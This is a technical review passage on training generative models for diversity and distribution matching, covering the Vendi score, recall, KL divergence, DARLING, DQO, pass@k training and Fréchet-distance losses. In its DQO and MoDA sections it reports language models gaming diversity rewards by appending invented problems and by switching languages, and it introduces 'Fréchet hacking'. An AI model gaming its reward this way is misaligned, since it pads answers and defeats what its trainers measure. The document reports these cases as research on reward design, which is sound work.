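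The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as the population shares of different species. The exponential of their entropy is then the effective number of species.

Suppose a generator makes two identical pictures of a dog and two identical pictures of a cat, and the encoder assigns dogs and cats zero similarity. The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2. If the four pictures are instead noise, with zero similarity to one another, all four eigenvalues are ¼ and the score is 4, the maximum for four samples. If the real data are half dogs and half cats, the noise scores twice as high as the set that matches the data.

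Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend reporting the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. That works for evaluation, because a reader can see both numbers. But training on the Vendi score alone rewards a model for producing noise.

Average pairwise distance has the same bias, and a high value doesn't require much variety. On a scale where identical answers are at distance 0, unrelated ones at 1 and opposite ones at 2, four mutually unrelated answers have an average distance of 1. Two copies of one answer and two copies of its opposite average 1.33, because four pairs are at distance 2 and two are at 0. The energy distance also rewards spread, but it balances that reward against the distance to real data.

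### Guiding and training with the Vendi score

For two samples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.5 the score is 1.75 and its derivative with respect to s is −0.96, so lowering the similarity to 0.49 raises the score by about 0.01. The gradient shrinks as the samples become less alike and reaches zero at s = 0. In a larger set, following the gradient raises small eigenvalues and lowers large ones, which moves samples in directions that few others occupy.

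Two papers disagree about whether this gradient exists. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) describes the score as differentiable and suggests adding it to training objectives. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) calls the original formula non-differentiable, because it requires breaking the matrix into independent directions, and introduces its own version. The disagreement is mostly about computation. The score changes smoothly with K as long as every eigenvalue is positive. But when two eigenvalues are equal, their directions are not unique, and the usual way of differentiating through the decomposition fails. Exact copies cause a separate problem, because they produce an eigenvalue of zero, where the slope of the logarithm is infinite.

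Pasarkar and Dieng define a family of Vendi scores that differ in their sensitivity to rare items. The score of order 2 can be computed without the decomposition, because it equals n² divided by the sum of the squared entries of K. For the two dogs and two cats, that is 16/8 = 2, as before.

Askari Hemmat and colleagues used the gradient to steer a trained text-to-image diffusion model, without changing its parameters, towards more varied pictures of everyday objects in different parts of the world, such as cars in Africa. Their method keeps the pictures it has already made. At every fifth step of making a new one, it estimates what the finished picture will look like and nudges the picture in progress in the direction that raises the Vendi score of the whole collection.

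Early tests produced unrealistic pictures, so the researchers added a second term. This term lowers the Vendi score between the new picture and two real photographs of the object, which keeps the picture similar to them. The table compares the versions on GeoDE, a collection of photographs taken by people living in each region. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | CLIPScore |
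|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Away from earlier pictures | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
| Towards two real photographs | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.261 |
| Both | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

Spreading the pictures apart raised recall but lowered precision and made the pictures match the prompt less closely. Some objects had unrealistic shapes and colours. The two real photographs alone gave most of the improvement without lowering precision, and adding the spreading term raised recall a little further.

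Bai and colleagues trained their music generator on the Vendi score, using DRAGON. They computed the score on each training batch with CLAP, an encoder for audio and text. The score rose by 40.84% over 2,185 test clips, but the music became distorted. They then randomly chose either the Vendi score or a learned rating of musical quality at each training step. The resulting model improved on both.

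They also found that training on the Fréchet audio distance of each song separately lowered the Vendi score by 17.7% on average, whereas training on the distance for a whole set of songs lowered it by only 3.2%. Comparing whole sets with real music thus preserved most of the diversity without a separate reward for it.

### Why recall has almost no gradient

Recall uses a sphere around each generated image in feature space, just large enough to reach that image's k-th nearest generated neighbour. It is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses spheres around the real images instead and is the share of those spheres that contain a generated image.

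Both measures are counts, so they block gradients as MAUVE's clusters do. If 612 of 1,000 real images lie inside a sphere, a small change to one generated image will almost always leave the count at 612, so the derivative is zero.

Recall would be a dangerous target even if it had a gradient. Suppose the real data lie between 0 and 1 and a generator produces just two samples, at −10 and +10. With k = 1, each sphere has a radius of 20, so together they contain all the real data and recall is 1, although neither sample is near the real data. Coverage would be zero, because its spheres depend only on the real data.

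Pasarkar and Dieng wrote in 2024 that enforcing diversity with FID, recall or coverage was "currently computationally impossible". This was already out of date for FID, since FastFID had trained on it in 2020. There are also ways around the counting problem.

One option is to replace the yes-or-no count with partial credit, using a smooth curve that falls from 1 inside a sphere to 0 outside. With a fairly sharp curve, such as a logistic function of width 0.1, a sample 0.2 outside a sphere gets a credit of 0.12, and moving it 0.05 closer raises this to 0.18. But a sample 2 units outside gets a credit of about two billionths and a negligible gradient, so a mode that the generator misses completely would stay missing. A wider curve gives useful gradients at greater distances, but makes the score a poorer approximation to the real count.

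Another option is to minimise the average distance from each real example to the nearest generated one. Ke Li and Jitendra Malik trained generators this way in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018). Every real example pulls a generated one towards it, however far away it is, so missing modes produce a gradient. But a generated example that isn't the nearest to any real one gets no correction, so the generator can produce nonsense alongside its good examples. Policy-gradient methods can also use the exact counts.

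### Forward and reverse divergence

Even a measure that is zero only for the true distribution can favour collapse when the model can't match that distribution exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence shows this well, because it gives different answers in its two directions. With P as the real distribution and Q as the model's,

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

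Suppose the real data are 49% dogs, 49% cats and 2% blurred pictures. One model has collapsed and produces almost nothing but dogs. Another produces all three kinds equally often. The Vendi scores below treat pictures of the same kind as identical and pictures of different kinds as unrelated.

| Distribution | Dogs, cats, blurred | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 |
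| Collapsed model | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.633 | 1.581 | 1.12 |
| Uniform model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.681 | 0.321 | 3.00 |

Lower is better for both divergences. The forward direction weights each kind by how common it is in the data, so the missing cats alone add 0.49 × log 49 = 1.91 to the collapsed model's total. The reverse direction weights each kind by how often the model produces it, so cats hardly count for the collapsed model, but the uniform model's many blurred pictures add 0.94 to its total. The collapsed model therefore scores better than the uniform one on reverse KL and worse on forward KL. On the Vendi score, the uniform model scores better than even the real data.

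Ordinary likelihood training minimises the forward direction. DRAGON's loss also starts from it, so as to cover as much of the good set as possible. Reinforcement learning for language models usually works in the reverse direction. It maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from a reference model, which is generally the model before training. This is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a target distribution proportional to

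$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y.

The target distribution can itself be narrow, so the reverse direction is not necessarily to blame for a loss of diversity. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the first answer is 2.7 times as likely as the second under the target. With β = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so a model that matched the target perfectly would almost never give the second answer. Most attempts to train language models for diversity change this target by changing the reward.

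### DARLING

Li and colleagues call their method DARLING. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A trained classifier decides which of the answers mean essentially the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

$$\text{reward}=\text{quality}\times\text{diversity}$$

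If two of four programming jokes use the same pun about bugs, those two each have a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have a diversity of 1. Training therefore favours the less common jokes among those of equal quality.

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The win rate below is from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o judged the answers.

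| Model and training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B: original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons each time.

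The count of distinct answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from NoveltyBench, whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in the reward. The maths results don't have this problem, because a program checks the final answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem. The average success rate for a single attempt (pass@1) was 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) was 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO.

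GRPO normally divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers have similar rewards, this turns tiny, noisy differences into large ones. Removing the division raised DARLING's count of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49.

### Training on pass@k

Since diversity helps when a model gets many attempts, another approach is to train on pass@k itself. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

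$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp}=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative is the problem's weight relative to ordinary training on single attempts. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a weight of 3.83. At 50% the weight is 0.06, and at 90% it is less than a millionth. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and puts almost no weight on nearly solved ones.

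*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used pass@k as a reward. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this doesn't explicitly make candidate solutions differ from one another. They are right for a single problem, because the pass@k weight changes the size of the update but not its direction. Five correct answers that use the same method count the same as five that use different methods.

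Pass@k encourages variety when the model can't predict which method a problem needs. Suppose method A works on 60% of such problems and method B on the other 40%. With one attempt, the best policy is always to use A. With two, the best policy is to use A 60% of the time on each attempt, which raises the success rate from 60% to 76%. With ten, the best share for A is only 51%. The best mix depends on k, and it happens to match the true proportions only at k = 2.

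### DQO and the appended text

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) worried that pairwise distance rewards a few far-apart clusters, so their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), measures diversity with a determinant instead. For each prompt, the model writes k answers and an encoder turns each into a vector of length 1. L is the matrix of the vectors' dot products, and its determinant is the squared volume the vectors span, which is zero if any two are identical.

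A score of exactly zero would be a problem, since the objective uses the logarithm. The researchers therefore add the identity matrix, I, and give each answer a bonus for what it contributes to the group:

$$b_i=\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where L₋ᵢ leaves out answer i. Four mutually unrelated answers each get log 2 = 0.69. If two of the four are identical, those two get 0.41 each and the others still get 0.69. If all four are the same, each gets 0.22. The full reward adds this bonus, multiplied by a weight α, to the quality score.

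In a small test, each model was asked 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A model trained with GRPO chose Tokyo 97 times. A model trained with pairwise distance as the diversity bonus chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. With the determinant as the bonus, the model named 11 cities and chose Budapest 45 times. The formula for the effective number, applied to these counts, gives 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 cities respectively. The determinant helped, though nearly half the answers were still the same city.

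On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DQO scored about the same as GRPO on pass@1 (76.3% against 76.8%) and higher on pass@10 (91.2% against 87.9%). An earlier method that rewards randomness in the choice of words scored slightly higher than DQO on both, at 77.0% and 92.6%, but it lowered quality on general instructions, while DQO raised it.

For these results, a reward model scored the quality of each whole response. The researchers had first tried the more usual reward for maths, which checks only the final answer, but the model learned to exploit it. Asked how many coins Gretchen had, it correctly answered 110 and then began an unrelated problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text could not affect the reward for correctness, because the model had already given its answer. But it changed the response's vector, and if each response added different unrelated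 text, all of them received a larger diversity bonus.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model adapted to the new reward. In one response, it correctly worked out how many hours Bobby spent on lunch and breaks, then invented and solved a new problem about how long he walked his dog.

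The repair failed because text can be on topic without being useful. A second word problem about Bobby resembles the prompt fairly closely, and the model can generate endless different ones. Suppose that adding such problems to four identical answers lowers their similarity to the prompt from 0.9 to 0.8 but raises the bonus from 0.22 to 0.69. The product rises from 0.20 to 0.55, so padding is still rewarded.

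The problem disappeared with the reward model, which presumably gives rambling responses lower scores. Chen and colleagues consider this a limitation of their method because reinforcement learning for reasoning generally relies on checking final answers.

### Quality gates

A gate restricts the diversity bonus to answers that pass a quality test. Hu and colleagues use correctness as the test, so a correct maths answer gets extra reward for wording or formulas that the other answers don't share. Their method scored 3.2 points higher than GRPO on benchmarks outside its training domain.

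They also offer a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof is hard to accept. By their own derivation, the total bonus for a response is proportional to its final diversity. If two correct answers earned the same reward without the bonus, the more distinctive one earns more with it, so a policy that always gives the less distinctive one is no longer optimal.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a more elaborate gate, in a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a short instruction such as "You are role 1" that changes only in its number. The reward for each answer is

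$$r_i=\lambda_q\,\text{quality}_i+\lambda_d\,\text{gate}_i\times\text{distance}_i+\text{penalties}_i$$

The distance is from each answer to the most similar of the other five, so a single outlier can't raise the other answers' bonuses. The penalties are for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting. A user who wants one ordinary answer can leave out the role instruction.

The gate is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the software scores five answers from the original model, takes a fraction of the gap between their average and best scores, and adds it to their worst score. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer can therefore pass even if it is worse than the original model's average.

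The title comes from a test in which the trained model, asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, gave 40 different ones, compared with 18 from the original model, Qwen3-8B. On held-out open-ended prompts, the effective number of different answers rose from 1.83 to 4.40, while a version of DARLING trained on the same data reached 2.33. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but more than four fifths of that gain came from two of them, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The rival methods also improved on those two, so the gate may not be the cause.

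Results elsewhere were mixed. When the task was to propose a scientific paper that builds on earlier ones, diversity hardly changed and quality fell slightly. For a version of the model that reasons before answering, the effective number of answers on NoveltyBench rose from 2.67 to 7.63, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The gate enforces a minimum quality only as scored by its own reward model, and NoveltyBench measures quality differently.

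Removing the gate was much worse. With only the diversity reward, the model gave the most varied answers of any version, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. The language penalty also mattered, because without it some models mixed languages, which made their answers appear more diverse.

### Multiplying and capping the bonus

Multiplying quality by diversity, as DARLING does, has a clear advantage when answers are either right or wrong, because a wrong answer gets no reward however original it is. When quality is graded, a poor but unusual answer can get more reward than a good one. If seven of eight answers are equivalent and perfect, each has a diversity of 1/7 and a reward of 0.14. An eighth answer with a quality of only 0.2 has a diversity of 1, so its reward is 0.2 and training favours it over the perfect ones. Multiplication also requires non-negative quality scores, because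 a bad answer with a negative score would be penalised less if it had many copies.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, multiplying and adding performed about equally well. Multiplying gave a win rate of 55.2% and 5.49 distinct answers, against 53.2% and 5.23 for adding, while adding did slightly better on a test of creative writing. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports more trouble with adding, because a small weight on diversity had little effect and weights of 10 and 100 reduced accuracy. The main advantage of multiplying is that researchers don't have to tune this weight.

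Multiplying quality by diversity doesn't make a poor diversity measure safe. Li and colleagues also multiplied quality by the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On maths problems, the model learned to switch languages or to add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 was 22.5%, below the 23.4% of plain GRPO.

A cap on the bonus limits how much quality a model will sacrifice for it, and the identity matrix in DQO acts as a cap. With the matrix at its usual weight of 1, an answer in a group of four unrelated ones gets a bonus 0.47 higher than an answer in a group of four copies. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is 2.12. When Chen and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.1 for general instructions, the share of distinct words doubled from 0.28 to 0.57, but the average reward for the best of ten answers fell from 8.74 to 6.38. Padding still increases the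 bonus until it reaches the cap.

None of these safeguards would have stopped the appended maths problems if only the final answer counted towards quality. A padded correct answer passes a correctness gate, keeps its full score under multiplication and can still receive a capped bonus. Padding has to lower the reward, either through a grader that scores the whole response or through a length penalty. Measuring diversity only up to the final answer could also help, but a model could then put the padding before it.

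The right amount of diversity is also still a choice. In the city test, the determinant led the model to recommend Budapest 45 times and Tokyo once. The objective contained no information about how often travellers would want either city. Feature matching uses such information, but it needs human answers to learn from.

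## What improved when image generators were trained on Fréchet distance?

The Fréchet distance penalises a generator whose images vary too little, so training on it needs no separate diversity bonus. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained several existing image generators with FD-loss. The distances in the loss fell, as expected. The better evidence that the images improved comes from outside the loss, including measures based on other encoders and human votes.

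### Results by encoder

Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of pMF-B for 50 epochs, using different encoders in the loss, then measured every copy with all six encoders. The encoder columns below give the ratios that make up FDr6, on which real validation photographs score 1. Bold marks the encoders used in each copy's loss.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FID | FDr6 |
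|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.42 | 6.63 |
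| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** | 10.84 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception | **0.53** | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | **6.83** | 13.75 | 0.89 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception, MAE | **0.56** | 0.85 | 4.65 | **2.36** | **6.94** | 9.81 | 0.94 | 4.20 |

In the five single-encoder rows, the bold figures form a diagonal, and each is the lowest in its column, which shows that the optimisation worked. Of the 25 ratios off the diagonal, 20 also improved after training, which should not happen if the generator had only exploited the quirks of one encoder. The five that got worse are all in the Inception and ConvNeXt columns, and they come from training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2.

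The CLIP column is the most informative because none of the losses included CLIP, so it is a held-out encoder for every row. Every copy improved on it, but by very different amounts. Training on Inception cut Inception's own ratio by 76% but CLIP's by only 10%, whereas training on SigLIP2 cut CLIP's by 53%. SigLIP2 and CLIP both learned from images paired with text, so they may miss some of the same flaws. But MAE learned without text, and training on it still reduced CLIP's ratio to 13.19.

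FDr6 is harder to interpret because it combines encoders used in the loss with held-out ones. *AdvFD* therefore also reports the average over just the held-out encoders, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, when the other three are in the loss. For the three-encoder copy of pMF-B, this average improved from 11.79 to 5.10, a drop of 57%, compared with 69% for FDr6. Most of the gain therefore carried over to encoders not used in training.

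Anyone judging by FID alone would have rejected the SigLIP2 copy, because its FID more than doubled. Yang and colleagues thought that the copies trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the Inception copy, which had the best FID. They based this on their own impression of sample images rather than a vote. Adding Inception to SigLIP2 lowered FID from 7.71 to 0.89, but CLIP's ratio rose from 10.84 to 13.75 and FDr6 hardly changed. Inception seems to have improved little here except FID. Adding MAE as well produced the best CLIP ratio in the table, and the researchers used these three encoders for most of their later experiments.

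The gains held for larger generators. After 100 epochs on the three encoders, the FID of pMF-H, which has 935 million parameters, fell from 2.29 to 0.77, and its FDr6 fell from 6.87 to 1.89. BAR-L, a strong generator without FD training, has an FDr6 of 3.57, but about four fifths of the gap between the two comes from the encoders in pMF-H's loss. On CLIP they score almost the same, with 5.77 for pMF-H and 5.98 for BAR-L. pMF-H's clearer advantage is speed. It makes an image in one pass through the network, while BAR-L needs 2,048 passes by Yang and colleagues' count.

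### From 200 passes to one

FD-loss can also make a slow generator fast. JiT-L starts from noise and removes it over 50 steps, which take 200 passes through the network. Yang and colleagues used a single pass, took the network's first prediction of the clean image as the output, and trained it with FD-loss for 50 epochs.

| Version of JiT-L | Passes | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
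| Original | 200 | 2.59 | 25.82 | 10.73 |
| Original, run once | 1 | 291.59 | 170.71 | 214.75 |
| Trained on Inception | 1 | 0.77 | 25.29 | 12.86 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 | 1 | 5.10 | 13.68 | 9.04 |
| Trained on SigLIP2, Inception, MAE | 1 | 0.85 | 11.30 | 3.29 |

The original generator doesn't produce a sensible picture in a single pass. Researchers usually make a one-pass version by training it to imitate the slow generator or by adding a discriminator. Here the only training signal was the mean and covariance of the features, and the loss didn't specify which picture each noise sample should become. The one-pass version trained with three encoders beat the 200-pass original even on CLIP. Training with Inception alone worked less well, giving a CLIP ratio almost the same as the original's and a worse FDr6.

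The original network had already learned a great deal about images. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that learning FD-loss needs by skipping multi-step training. They first trained a network to restore photographs mixed with a fixed proportion of noise, then applied 20 epochs of FD-loss with the same three encoders. A small model reached an FDr6 of 4.95 when the mixture was 80% noise, but a much worse 50.06 when it was 100% noise and the input contained nothing of the photograph. FD-loss therefore doesn't need a finished generator to start from, but the network must first be trained to recover real images.

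Results improved when Park and colleagues extended the restoration stage for a larger model from 20 epochs to 160 and kept the FD-loss stage the same. FDr6 improved from 5.46 to 3.29 and recall from 0.53 to 0.60. FID moved only from 1.07 to 0.94, barely reflecting an improvement that was clear in the other measures.

The evidence from FD-loss itself on text-to-image generation consists of sample pictures. Yang and colleagues converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with 2.5 billion parameters, to generate images in one pass instead of 56. Its outputs kept recognisable content from the prompts and took on the look of the reference images, because a distribution-comparison loss pulls a generator towards whatever reference set it is given. Training on web photographs made the outputs more photographic, while training on 60,000 stylised images from GPT-4o made them look like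 illustrations.

*Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* used a kernel distance (MMD) instead of FD to convert FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-step model. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt, rose from 0.794 to 0.826. On ImageNet, PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, gave a higher score to the MMD-trained generator than to the previous best one-step generator for 71.2% of matched samples. The training loss included neither GenEval nor PickScore.

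### Precision and recall

Precision and recall help show whether the images became better, more varied or both. The figures below are for 100 epochs of training on the three encoders.

| Generator | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| pMF-H | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| JiT-L (200 passes before, one after) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

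Recall rose by between 0.07 and 0.12, so the generators now cover more of the variety in the photographs. Precision fell slightly. Both changes brought the generators closer to real validation photographs, which have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. Lower precision normally suggests worse images, but before training the generators probably exceeded 0.75 because they produced mostly typical pictures and few of the unusual ones that real collections contain.

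pMF-H even exceeds the photographs on recall, at 0.68, which can hardly mean that it is more varied than real life. Since stray images can inflate recall, small differences in it aren't reliable evidence of useful variety.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also had people compare images, partly to check whether they had found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, they saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The participants didn't know where the images came from, and the left-right order was random.

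One set of trials compared generators before and after training with FD-loss, using the same starting noise for both versions. The version trained with FD-loss did better in all three families of generator: pixel-MeanFlow, JiT and improved MeanFlow, which works on compressed images. Every generator ran at the settings that gave it the best FID, so the original JiT used its full 200 passes, while the FD-loss version that did better used one.

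The other set of trials compared generated images with real validation photographs. pMF-H after training with FD-loss did best of the generators, but participants still preferred the photographs.

This is the most direct evidence that FD-loss improves images, but all the trained generators in the study used the three-encoder loss, so the votes don't show that training on FID alone makes better pictures. The participants judged fidelity, and nine images of one class give little evidence of how much of the class a generator covers. The study also had only seventeen participants, although each voted many times.

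### Better than real photographs

The votes conflict with FID. The validation photographs score 1.68, while pMF-H scores 0.77 after training on three encoders and 0.72 after training on Inception alone.

The score compares means and covariances, which explains the apparent conflict. FD-loss adjusts a generator to match these statistics of the training set, while the validation photographs are a separate sample that was not adjusted in this way. A generator can therefore match the statistics better than real photographs do, even though its individual images still contain visible faults. Similarly, Chen's artificial features scored far better than real ones.

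Chance differences between samples are probably only part of the explanation. The generators' scores also come from 50,000 images, so they include sampling error too. If that error is about the same size for the photographs, it accounts for at most about 0.7 of their 1.68. The rest would then come from a small systematic difference between the two sets of photographs, which a generator trained to match one of them doesn't share.

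A model can get a better FID than real images, which score 1.68, without being trained on FID directly. BAR-L has an FID of 1.01. Park and colleagues trained their main model with a different distribution loss and without Inception, and it has an FID of 1.19. They left FD-loss's 0.72 out of their comparison because it came from optimising the distance directly. Below 1.68, a further drop in FID is weak evidence of greater realism for any of these models.

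The same problem is starting to appear on other encoders. After three-encoder training, pMF-H scores below 1 on Inception (0.46), MAE (0.35) and ConvNeXt (0.57), although ConvNeXt was not in the loss. It remains above 1 on DINOv2 (1.74), SigLIP2 (2.46) and CLIP (5.77). In FDr6, a better-than-real ratio on one encoder offsets a poor one on another, so a generator could reach an FDr6 of 1 while its images were still easy to distinguish from photographs using some encoders. The effect on pMF-H is modest. Counting every ratio below 1 as exactly 1 would raise its FDr6 from 1.89 to 2.16.

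### Training only the decoder

In many image generators, one part produces a compressed code and a second part, the decoder, turns the code into pixels. Developers train the decoder on codes made from real photographs, but in use it receives generated codes, which may differ slightly. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this mismatch by freezing the first part and applying FD-loss to the decoder alone, again with Inception, MAE and SigLIP2.

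One epoch lowered FDr6 by between 34.0% and 59.6% across 11 generators. It took only three to eight hours on a single H100 GPU, including the time to generate the codes. Training the first part with FD-loss took between 16 and 1,489 hours on the same hardware.

The two kinds of training can be combined for a larger improvement. VAR-d24 builds an image from discrete tokens, which normally block the gradient, but *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) introduced a way to apply FD-loss to such generators, using an approximate gradient through the token choices. Training the part of VAR-d24 that chooses the tokens lowered its FDr6 from 6.79 to 2.65, and then training the decoder lowered it to 1.67, a better score than pMF-H's.

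Results were more mixed on the held-out encoders. Scores measured with DINOv2 and CLIP improved for all 11 generators, whether or not the generator's first part had already had FD training. Scores measured with ConvNeXt got worse for five of the 11 generators without earlier FD training and nine of the 11 with it. The decoders also became less accurate at reproducing real photographs from their codes. For VAR-d24, the signal-to-noise ratio of these reproductions fell from 24.4 to 20.4 decibels.

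A decoder has limited control over what a picture shows, because the code already largely determines that. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from texture and fine detail. If so, FDr6 can fall by half with little change in the objects shown. Fang and colleagues relied on automatic metrics and sample pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a viewer would notice.

### Medical scans and speech

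In medical imaging, generated images can be tested without using an encoder to score them. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with generators that produce a scan to match a given outline of the organ and tumour. They fine-tuned these generators with FD-loss and used the synthetic scans as extra training data for a second network, which learns to outline tumours. They tested that network on real scans from patients whose images had not been used to train the generators.

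The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the network's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. The LiTS and MCT datasets contain liver CT scans, and BraTS contains brain MRI scans. Ordinary augmentation means rotating, stretching and otherwise altering the real scans.

| Extra training data | LiTS tumours | MCT tumours | BraTS enhancing tumour |
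|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 44.9 | 60.8 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic scans, no FD-loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Synthetic scans, FD-loss | 52.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

FD-loss made the synthetic scans more useful in all three collections. For the liver tumours, they were also clearly better than ordinary augmentation. On the brain scans, ordinary augmentation still had the best Dice score, but FD-loss gave the most accurate tumour boundaries.

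Whether FD-loss helped depended on the encoder. The liver results use MedDINOv3, which was trained on 3.9 million CT images. With Inception, the tumour score was 44.5 on LiTS and 55.8 on MCT, worse than with no FD-loss. A version of Inception trained on medical scans did even worse on MCT, at 52.4, so medical training alone didn't make an encoder suitable. Marshall and colleagues chose the best encoder for each collection using the same tumour scores they report, which probably makes the results look better than they should. On LiTS, the second-best encoder scored 47.7, barely above the 46.9 without FD-loss.

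On LiTS, training on only one half of the Fréchet distance gave worse scores than leaving the generator unchanged. Matching only the means gave a score of 27.3, and matching only the covariances gave 41.7, so the benefit depended on matching the two together.

Human evaluation was less encouraging for speech: in listening tests, people showed no reliable preference for a generator fine-tuned on Fréchet distance over the original. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, fine-tuned the generator using features from Whisper and another speech-recognition model. The word error rate, the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the generated speech, fell from 2.23% to 1.41%, but that measure is close to the training signal because the encoders are themselves speech recognisers.

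## How do models exploit what the metric cannot see?

Improving the speech generator's score did not reliably make its speech sound better to listeners. In other experiments, the score improved while the outputs became visibly worse. Both are forms of over-optimisation, which *AdvFD* calls Fréchet hacking when the score is a Fréchet distance computed with fixed encoders. Researchers have caused it deliberately, and it has also appeared in ordinary training runs.

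### Why encoders have blind spots

A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, which Inception-v3 reduces to 2,048 features. Any picture can therefore be changed slightly in at least 194,560 independent ways that, to a first approximation, leave its features the same. These changes depend on how the encoder was trained.

Inception learned to recognise objects. It should give the same answer for a sharp photograph of a spaniel and a slightly blurred one, so its training favours features that blur hardly affects. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that this puts recognition features at odds with human judgement, because people care about sharpness, texture and whether neighbouring parts of a picture fit together. They support this with a result from information theory. If q is an image's quality,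 x is the image and φ(x) is its feature vector, then

$$I(q;\phi(x))\;\le\;I(q;x)$$

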